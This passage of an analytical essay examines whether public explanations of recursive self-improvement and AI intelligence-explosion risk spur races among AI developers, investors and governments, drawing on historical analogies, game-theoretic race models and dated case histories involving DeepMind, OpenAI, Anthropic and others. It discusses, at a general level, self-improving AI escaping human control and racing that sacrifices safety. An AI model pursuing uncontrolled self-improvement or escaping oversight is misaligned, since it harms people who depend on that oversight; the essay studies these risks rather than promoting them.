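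These accounts are consistent if al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and American warnings turned its attention to biological ones. Without the warnings, it would almost certainly have kept seeking such weapons, and might have become interested in biological ones later or through news of other attacks. The memorandum is therefore decent evidence that publicity redirected an existing ambition, but poor evidence that it created that ambition.

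Al-Zawahiri had learned from his enemies that the weapons were easy to make, but his programme did badly. Its budget was between $2,000 and $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed and was dismissed by al-Zawahiri in 2000. The next person in charge had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion in 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the work had gone further than intelligence agencies first thought, but Pita and Gunaratna still see repeated failure to recruit qualified scientists as the programme's defining feature.

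Cohen's warning described the harm without explaining how to cause it, so leaving out such instructions would not have made it safe. Mass death is what attracts a terrorist, whereas few AI developers want to lose control of their systems, so a warning about losing control should tempt them much less. A better parallel for AI is the claim that whoever automates research first will gain a decisive military or commercial advantage, because a government or an investor might want that advantage.

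### Which lessons survive

Attention can redirect an actor that already has the means to act. In 1939 the British and German governments had physicists, laboratories and a war to prepare for, and a few letters were enough to start official work. Al-Qaeda had the motive but lacked the scientists, and its interest produced very little. Similarly, public explanations of recursive self-improvement are unlikely to change much at the leading AI companies, which have already decided to pursue it, or among enthusiasts without data centres. The actors to worry about are those in between, such as a government with plenty of computing power but no plan to automate AI research, or a large technology company that has been spending its money on something else. There can't be many of these, but even one joining would make a race harder to stop.

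People can also learn from silence, particularly when it follows openness. Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the missing papers because he knew what the journals had contained before. A competitor can do the same if an AI company stops reporting a figure it used to publish. Openly marked omissions also reveal something, but less. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence could speed up other developers, any competitor who read the explanation learned that the evidence was worth having.

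The people who notice when papers stop appearing are mostly specialists with a reason to look. An American voter in 1942 had no reason to count physics papers, so censorship hid the bomb project better from the public than from Flyorov. That supports Kokotajlo's complaint that secrecy mainly excludes the people who might have supervised the work. But the measurement Fermi withheld may have sent German scientists the wrong way, so this doesn't justify publishing everything. Secrecy worked best for particular results that rivals had not yet found, and badly for the general possibility of a bomb, which they could work out for themselves.

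## What models of forecasts and races predict

Unlike historical cases, a formal model can show what would have happened if the publicity had been different, though only for the simplified people in it. Social scientists have modelled how a public forecast changes the event it describes, and game theorists have modelled how rivals react to what they learn about a technology race.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

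The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money, which ruins it. A prediction about people becomes part of the situation they react to, unlike a prediction about Halley's comet, which has no effect on the comet's orbit. Merton also describes an arms race between nations that expect war, which is similar to the escalation that Huang's podcast host described.

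Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that are initially false. People now use it more loosely, for any public forecast that makes its own outcome more likely. Merton also noticed that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. If a race to automate AI research follows years of predictions of one, we won't be able to tell from the race alone whether the forecasters foresaw it or helped cause it.

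In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, a prophecy that changes behaviour so much that it fails. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road and so fills the road with drivers.

A forecast can make an event more or less likely, depending on who hears it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. On this view, a forecast of an AI race would tend to make the race more likely if it mostly reached developers who race because others are racing, and less likely if enough of the audience responded by trying to stop the race.

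This creates a problem for an honest forecaster, because publishing a number may be enough to make it wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that the problem ruled out reliable economic forecasting. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who was interested in election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, who studied prices, argued that a correct public forecast is still possible in principle. Let p be the published chance of some event, and let f(p) be the actual chance once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is accurate if

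p = f(p)

At least one such p exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump. If the forecast is 0, the actual chance can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the actual chance can't be higher. So as p rises from 0 to 1, f(p) starts at or above p and ends at or below it. Because f is continuous, f(p) must equal p for at least one value of p.

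An invented example shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose that an intelligence explosion within some period has a 40% chance if nobody reacts to forecasts of it. Builders react to a published forecast p by adding 0.20p to that chance, and regulators react by taking away 0.35p:

f(p) = 0.40 + 0.20p − 0.35p

Setting f(p) equal to p gives 0.40 / 1.15, or about 0.35. A forecaster who published the original 40% would be wrong, because the reactions would bring the chance down to 34%. If the technology and everything else stay the same but regulators react weakly, taking away only 0.05p, the accurate forecast rises to 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47.

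Exaggeration has opposite effects in the two versions. A forecast of 90% would lower the chance of an intelligence explosion to 26.5% if regulators react strongly, but raise it to 53.5% if they react weakly. A writer who wanted to prevent an explosion would therefore be tempted to overstate the danger in the first case and keep quiet in the second, neither of which would produce an accurate forecast.

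There may also be several accurate forecasts, some with much worse outcomes than others. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, and readers whose reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% come true. The 60% forecast is unstable. Under their formula, if the newspaper published 70%, the actual chance would be nearly 72%, and repeated corrections would bring the forecast close to 90%. If it started from 50%, corrections would take it down towards 10%. Choosing which accurate forecast to publish therefore amounts to choosing how likely the bank is to fail. The AI example has only one accurate forecast because each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the outcome by only 0.15 points.

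Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster who maximizes their expected score will generally publish an inaccurate number, because a slightly wrong forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. In the AI example with strong regulators, a forecaster scored on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a common method, does best by publishing about 36.5%, after which the actual chance is about 34.5%. That error is small, but errors of more than five to ten per cent were common in their simulations.

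The 1954 result also requires society to react continuously to forecasts, which may not hold because governments often act at thresholds. Suppose the chance is 60% if the forecast is below 50%, but a forecast of 50% or more triggers a ban that cuts the chance to 30%. Then no single forecast is accurate. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the proof has withstood several mathematical objections, but some critics think society so rarely reacts continuously that the proof hardly ever applies. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses newer statistical methods to prove that accurate prediction is always possible,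 however forecasts influence events.

Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know f, including how many people will believe the forecast. Nobody knows f for an intelligence explosion, which is the more serious obstacle in practice for AI. The theory is still useful because it shows that somebody would need to measure whether builders or regulators respond more strongly to the same publicity.

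### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Race models describe a few competitors instead of the general public. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

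The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

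| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader with a rival just behind it drops nearly all its precautions. When teams know only their own capabilities, mainly the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Adding a third team raises the risk in every row, which is a reason to worry about publicity that attracts even one new competitor. With a larger μ, though, an extra team can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

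Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but their formulas contain exceptions. For example, when enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk of disaster is 78% if two teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everything. The safest case also requires teams to be ignorant of their own abilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI was. A company that now measures how much of its research AI performs knows something about its own abilities, whether or not it says so in public.

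Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete, and the chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m, called decisiveness, is how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10.

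Revealing capabilities can make a race safer by showing states that they are far apart, since the one behind then has little reason to cut corners. It can also make the race more dangerous if states learn that they are close and both sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a state too little to justify the risk.

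This suggests that explaining recursive self-improvement could matter even without news about any particular company. Such an explanation often implies that a small lead would grow as AI systems improved their successors. Readers who accept this will think the race is more decisive, and in the model, a more decisive race is more dangerous under most settings. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could add to the risk. Their example, the excitement about language models at the time, now looks like a poor one, but the warning doesn't depend on it. The warning also applies to confident claims about an explosion, because there is little evidence on whether software progress would keep accelerating.

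They illustrate the model with four historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the United States was behind in missiles, and the Americans responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, openly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind and set off the Space Race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Most countries that were obviously far behind the nuclear powers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

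A single case for each prediction, chosen afterwards, illustrates the prediction but doesn't test it much. South Africa is also an odd example of a small gap, since it was far behind the superpowers. The missile case is the most useful for thinking about AI, because an exaggerated claim of progress seems to have encouraged the competition it was supposed to discourage. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think credible information about the real Soviet arsenal might have prevented that race.

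### Whether to start at all

In both of these models, the race is already under way. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two parties who are each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer heard some people describe this choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if neither does. Others disagreed, so Conitzer worked out when the description is right.

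A side that starts a project gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both sides. (This is not the r that Chan and colleagues use for returns to research effort.) Suppose first that the damage from two projects adds up. If r is below 1/2, both sides are better off if both start than if neither does. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is above 1, starting harms even the side that starts, so each side should hold back whatever the other does.

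The result changes if a second project adds no damage, for example because these systems either always end in catastrophe or never do. With r at 1.5, each side gets 0 if neither starts and −0.5 if both start. A side that holds back while the other starts gets −1.5. Holding back is best if the other side holds back, but starting is best if the other side starts, so there are two equilibria.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be highly flammable. Both like candles, and if one is going to light them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks habit could lead people into this absurd position, if small candles had never caused a fire and then only large ones were on sale. AI developers may similarly expect everyone to continue because everyone always has. A forecast that rivals will certainly go ahead would strengthen that expectation, even if it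 contained no technical information.

A second invented example helps separate the effects of different kinds of news. Two governments each decide whether to hold back or race, and the table shows what a government gets from each choice.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government gets 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, but if both race they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also assigns 0 to a side that holds back alone and 1 to each side when both race.

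Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability d of a disaster that gives everyone −5 instead of these payoffs. A government that races alone gets 4 with probability 1 − d and −5 with probability d, which averages 4 − 9d. The other payoffs change in the same way, except that they stay the same if both governments hold, because there is then no danger.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
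| **Hold** | 3 | −5d |
| **Race** | 4 − 9d | 1 − 6d |

If the rival holds, holding is better when 3 is greater than 4 − 9d, that is, when d exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Mutual holding then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too, because 1 − 6d is greater than −5d for any d below 1. If the rival is racing, a government faces danger whether or not it joins in, and joining gives it some chance of a benefit.

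**News of the danger** can therefore make restraint possible, but doesn't ensure it. It also reduces how much the governments need to trust each other. Holding is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold is at least (1 − d) / 8d. When d is 1/9, a government has to be certain that its rival will hold. It needs to think the chance is at least one in two when d is 20%, and at least one in eight when d is 50%.

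In this game, a warning works only if both governments believe it. Suppose one thinks d is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first government realises this, it expects −0.2 from racing and −1 from holding, so it races too.

**News of the prize** has the opposite effect. If publicity persuades both governments that racing alone is worth 6 instead of 4, the temptation to break a mutual halt rises from 1 to 3 when there is no danger. The danger needed to make mutual holding an equilibrium rises from 1/9 (about 11%) to 3/11 (about 27%). With d at 20%, the governments could previously have held back together. Now racing alone gives 3.8, compared with 3 for a mutual halt, so each would race even if it fully trusted the other to hold back. Publicising only a larger prize therefore strengthens the incentive to race and can cancel the effect of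 a warning that everyone believes. Many explanations of recursive self-improvement describe both the prize and the danger, and whether such an explanation helps or harms in this game depends on which belief it changes more.

The game does not include **news of a rival's progress**, but a warning can reveal such progress by accident. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a competitor may guess that the laboratory has made a breakthrough and speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The competitor knows this, so it treats a published warning as weaker evidence of a breakthrough.

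Ding proves that if a laboratory's only benefit from issuing warnings is protection from an accident that would harm it too, its warnings reduce the risk of that accident, even though they provoke the competitor. Publishing has a downside for the laboratory, so it would not publish unless the warning reduced the risk. If the laboratory also receives outside rewards, such as subsidies or favourable publicity, its warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk. In a numerical example with a moderate reward, the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points. With a larger reward, the competitor always speeds up, and the chance rises by 0.077 percentage points. If laboratories with the moderate reward can also report confidentially to defenders, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the risk falls by more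 than six times as much.

A warning deserves somewhat less trust if it also helps the company issuing it attract customers or investors. The model may also be too optimistic about warnings of an intelligence explosion. Ding has in mind dangers such as software flaws, which defenders can fix once they know about them. No comparable fix exists for self-improving AI systems, so the protective benefit of a warning may be smaller or slower, while a competitor could react just as fast.

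### What the models leave out

Most of these games have two players, and none has more than a few. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The games also treat each company or government as a single decision-maker, with no voters, dissenting staff or investors. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes entry into the race as given, so it can't show whether publicity attracts newcomers. That may be the most serious risk of explaining the feedback loop to a wide audience. The forecasting example includes regulators, but they follow a fixed formula that doesn't account for what other countries are doing.

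The race models also fix in advance how much everyone knows, but real competition may change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. If so, publicity that starts a race could be followed by much less public information about its progress.

The one-off games leave out time, and including it strengthens the case for openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Prompt reports of internal progress could therefore help keep an agreement in place, but without an agreement, the same reports might make a rival speed up, as in Ding's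 model.

Rivals can also make deals. *The IAEA Solution* examines pacts in which the side that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but if the rewards for being first are high, it works only for certain gaps between the two sides. Negotiators would then need to know roughly how large the gap was, so information that looks harmful in the simpler models could also help rivals reach a deal.

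Conitzer admits that there may never be a single moment when someone deliberately starts recursive self-improvement. Companies are more likely to hand over one task at a time to AI, and a government could find that its rival had started without either of them having decided to. Conitzer suggests that people could create a clear decision by defining a red line. Both sides would have to agree on what crossing it looked like, which seems hard to do without explaining the process in some detail.

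## Whether earlier explanations moved AI developers, investors and governments

The models don't establish whether builders or regulators react more strongly to publicity. AI's history offers some evidence, since people have published warnings about self-improving machines for more than twenty years, and some of their readers later founded leading AI companies. The people involved often claim that a warning led to a company or a policy. Judging such a claim requires checking the dates and what those people already intended to do.

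### Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent most of the previous two decades warning that AGI might kill everyone, so if Altman was right, those warnings helped speed up the development of the technology he feared.

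DeepMind's funding is the best documented part of this history. Yudkowsky hosted an annual conference on AI, and according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind. Business Insider adds that Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, opened with a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

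Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel at the conference, so he had already decided what he wanted to build. The conference gave him access to Thiel, which may have mattered a good deal when few investors would have listened. Thiel also paid for the conference, so he was interested in AI before Hassabis approached him. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces much of that interest to Yudkowsky, who also inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders. But Hagey notes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to accelerate "the singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. His early audience therefore heard him promote the singularity as well as warn about it, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two.

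### Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which explains how a self-improving AI could escape human control, came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog early the next year. In December 2015 they and several others announced OpenAI. The book may have helped lead to a company that set out to build superintelligence, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

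Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made better evidence public. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman doesn't mention Bostrom in the email. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Windows Central, says Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared DeepMind's Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator.

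The trial in spring 2026 was about a different question. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the company's nonprofit mission to enrich themselves, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Both sides had reasons to describe the founding flatteringly, so an email from before the quarrel is better evidence than anyone's testimony.

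The book could still have contributed. Musk and Altman had little reason to fear Google's lead unless they believed that AGI would be enormously powerful, and Bostrom had made the fullest public case for that. But they could have got that belief from Yudkowsky or from watching DeepMind, and they would have distrusted Google even without the book. The email is most useful for showing how a warning can become a reason to build. Altman took the danger seriously, concluded that nobody could stop AGI from being built, and decided he wanted someone he trusted to build it.

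Another exhibit shows that Altman expected publicity to keep competitors out. In an October 2022 email that Willison reproduces, he told OpenAI's board that releasing a small model for anyone to run would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones. He added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He was talking about a product, not an explanation. He may also have been wrong, since investors poured money into new AI companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later.

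### *Situational Awareness* and the Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison and also named China as the rival, so the commissioners may have got the idea from him.

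The commission had plenty of other places to get the phrase "AGI Manhattan Project", which was circulating in Washington seven years before the commission used it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race framing to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

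Many other companies used the same argument in those years. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military, pressed for more Pentagon spending on it, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. An earlier national commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had asked in 2021 for a fivefold increase. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI, also advised Palantir's chief executive.

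This history makes it unlikely that Aschenbrenner's essay gave US officials the idea of a race. It doesn't prove that lobbying did, because officials also had China's published plan to worry about. Transformer's evidence is strongest on the companies' motives, which they would have had without the essay. They used the race to argue for military contracts and looser rules and, in 2024, against a California bill that would have required safety tests.

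The essay probably did more to move investors. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The essay was in effect the fund's prospectus, so it almost certainly helped to attract the money. But when a fund buys existing shares, the money mostly goes to other shareholders, so it helps companies to build only indirectly, by raising their share prices. The fund is also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing in data centres.

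By spring 2026, Transformer had found few signs in Chinese policy that American talk of a race had provoked China into one. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, its latest five-year plan promises only to explore ways of developing general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. But the talk may have hurt advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan whose first line announced a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but the effect it describes is more plausible than a secret Chinese AGI programme.

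### *AI 2027* and the Vice President

*AI 2027* reached the US vice president about seven weeks after it came out. In May 2025, JD Vance told a New York Times podcast that he had read the paper by one of the show's recent guests, evidently Kokotajlo. Asked whether the United States would pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario while discussing an arms race with China.

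Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* was published, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. His interview answers therefore don't prove that the scenario taught him to think in terms of a race, as a critic might claim. If the scenario changed anything, it may have made him more willing to treat a pause as an open question, but the interviewer's question could explain that equally well.

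Several months after publishing the scenario, its forecasters moved their estimate for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as their new date for superintelligence. If the forecast had been guiding AI developers and investors, the later dates should have cooled their enthusiasm. But OpenAI kept its target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and investors were soon paying billions for shares in startups with no product. Perhaps a dramatic forecast gets far more attention than its correction, or perhaps few developers and investors had relied on the forecast to begin with. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus had dismissed parts of the scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and people who agreed with him presumably didn't change their plans in response to the forecast or its revision.

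### *When AI builds itself*

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, is the best recent case because many events happened around it and most have exact dates. Co-author Jack Clark explained its purpose in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. He said that the company has always found it best "to socialize the concept", and that it wanted lawmakers to understand recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest.

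The text describes three possible futures: progress stalls, people keep directing research that AI largely carries out, or AI builds its own successors. Anthropic thought things were heading toward the second, and wrote that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable. It also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The post had gone viral by the next day, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the clearest claim that AI developers responded. It says that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suddenly spread on social media and that companies "took advantage" of the attention, giving as examples a statement by OpenAI and a new laboratory at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also quotes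 an analyst, Michael Spencer, who had noticed that the latest very large seed rounds, the first money a startup raises, were for companies working on recursive self-improvement.

The order of events makes most of that impossible:

| Date | Event | Could Anthropic's text have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman describes a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement | No |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces goals of a research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 | No |
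| April 2026 | A leading machine learning conference hosts a workshop on recursive self-improvement | No |
| 14 May 2026 | The startup Recursive Superintelligence announces $650 million in funding | No |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI writes that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement | No, unless it knew what Anthropic was about to publish |
| **4 June 2026** | **Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*** | |
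| 5 June 2026 | Sakana AI announces its laboratory | Perhaps the timing, but hardly the laboratory |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI lists an automated AI researcher among its three main goals | Perhaps the wording, but not the goal |
| 28 July 2026 | Recursive Superintelligence announces a $410 million computing deal | Possibly, but the company and its first funding came earlier |

The statement that supposedly took advantage of Anthropic's publicity comes from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June. It proposes federal regulation, and Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* connects its timing to a new White House executive order on AI. OpenAI had also been talking about recursive self-improvement for a year. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's "larval version" remark, and in February 2026 the company said that a new coding model had helped to build itself, according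 to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026).

OpenAI's plan of 8 June is a better candidate. The plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), calls for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, and it came out four days after Anthropic had discussed a pause. Amir, a TechRadar contributor, thinks one could read it as a reply to Anthropic, but suspects that its main purpose was to make OpenAI look magnanimous before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had also already asked, in late 2025, whether the whole field should slow as it approached recursive self-improvement. Anthropic may have affected when OpenAI raised the idea again, but there is no sign that it affected what OpenAI was building.

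**Sakana AI.** API Evangelist's *AIがAIを作る* (2026) dates the launch of Sakana AI's laboratory to 5 June. A laboratory takes time to plan, but a company can choose to announce it when the subject is getting attention. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* never mentions Anthropic and presents the laboratory as the continuation of two years' work. One of the company's earlier projects, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrote its own code and more than doubled its score on a software engineering test. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* discusses both the launch and Anthropic's warning but doesn't suggest that one led to the other.

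Japan has much less computing power than the United States or China, and Sakana is building AI that improves itself efficiently in the hope that such countries can still develop frontier systems. That prospect might draw in a government that had assumed it could not compete. Sakana's announcement ends by inviting researchers and engineers to apply for jobs. Anthropic's publicity may well have brought the announcement more readers, and if so, it would have helped an existing project recruit.

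Recursive Superintelligence was a four-month-old startup when it raised $650 million, three weeks before Anthropic's text appeared. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reports that it had fewer than 30 employees and no product, and that investors valued it at $4.65 billion. GV, Google's venture capital arm and one of the lead investors, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the industry needs new approaches to complement the usual way of training models. In the July deal that Amazon (2026) announced, Recursive contracted to run its research system on Amazon's computers. Having just raised money for AI research, Recursive would have needed to buy computing power whatever Anthropic had written.

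This rules out one text as a cause, but not publicity in general. The investors who funded Recursive in the spring could have been responding to OpenAI's announcement the previous October, or to two years of talk about intelligence explosions. Academic interest was growing too. The organisers of the April workshop told the conference that they expected more than 500 people, according to the online magazine Foom. David Krueger, who worked on the interview study of AI researchers, told the magazine that it was "unconscionable" to treat the subject like any other maths problem. The lead organiser replied that the work was at an early stage and that research on its safety would be very welcome. Neither was reacting to a warning from Anthropic, which came months later.

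Later in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations says the order cited undefined national security concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether the text about self-improvement influenced it. Anthropic also reportedly had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, which would have given officials a much closer view of its models than any blog post could.

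Anthropic's warning clearly changed what people talked about. Two months after it appeared, Der Spiegel (2026) quoted it to introduce German readers to recursive self-improvement. That attention can be traced directly to the text, but only as far as the magazine's readers. The warning may also have helped Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the text along with a lot of sincere belief. Buyers could also consider Anthropic's fast-growing sales, so it would be very hard to say how much the warning influenced them.

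### Reasons that builders already had

The strongest evidence that the leading companies didn't need persuading predates most of these publications. The Information's newsletter reported in 2025 that an AI system able to do AI research had been "the holy grail for companies like OpenAI for quite a while". In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that the 25 researchers he interviewed in 2025 described regular discussions of recursive self-improvement that reached chief executives. Six of them expected whoever achieved it first to pull permanently ahead of everyone else. Field also describes market pressure to build such systems whether or not a company can do it safely.

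OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. By August 2026 its typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and the heaviest users were spending over $7,000, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Companies keep paying that much because they think the agents are useful, not because an essay persuaded them.

Individual builders give other reasons. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, says he has thought about the risks for over a decade and lost sleep over them. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he explains that he expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the dangers, and thinks self-improving AI can help find flaws in AI systems. He also believes it is "inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", so the best thing he can do is help make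 it safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the industry to slow down, but his strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Kahn calls this circular because the proposed answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

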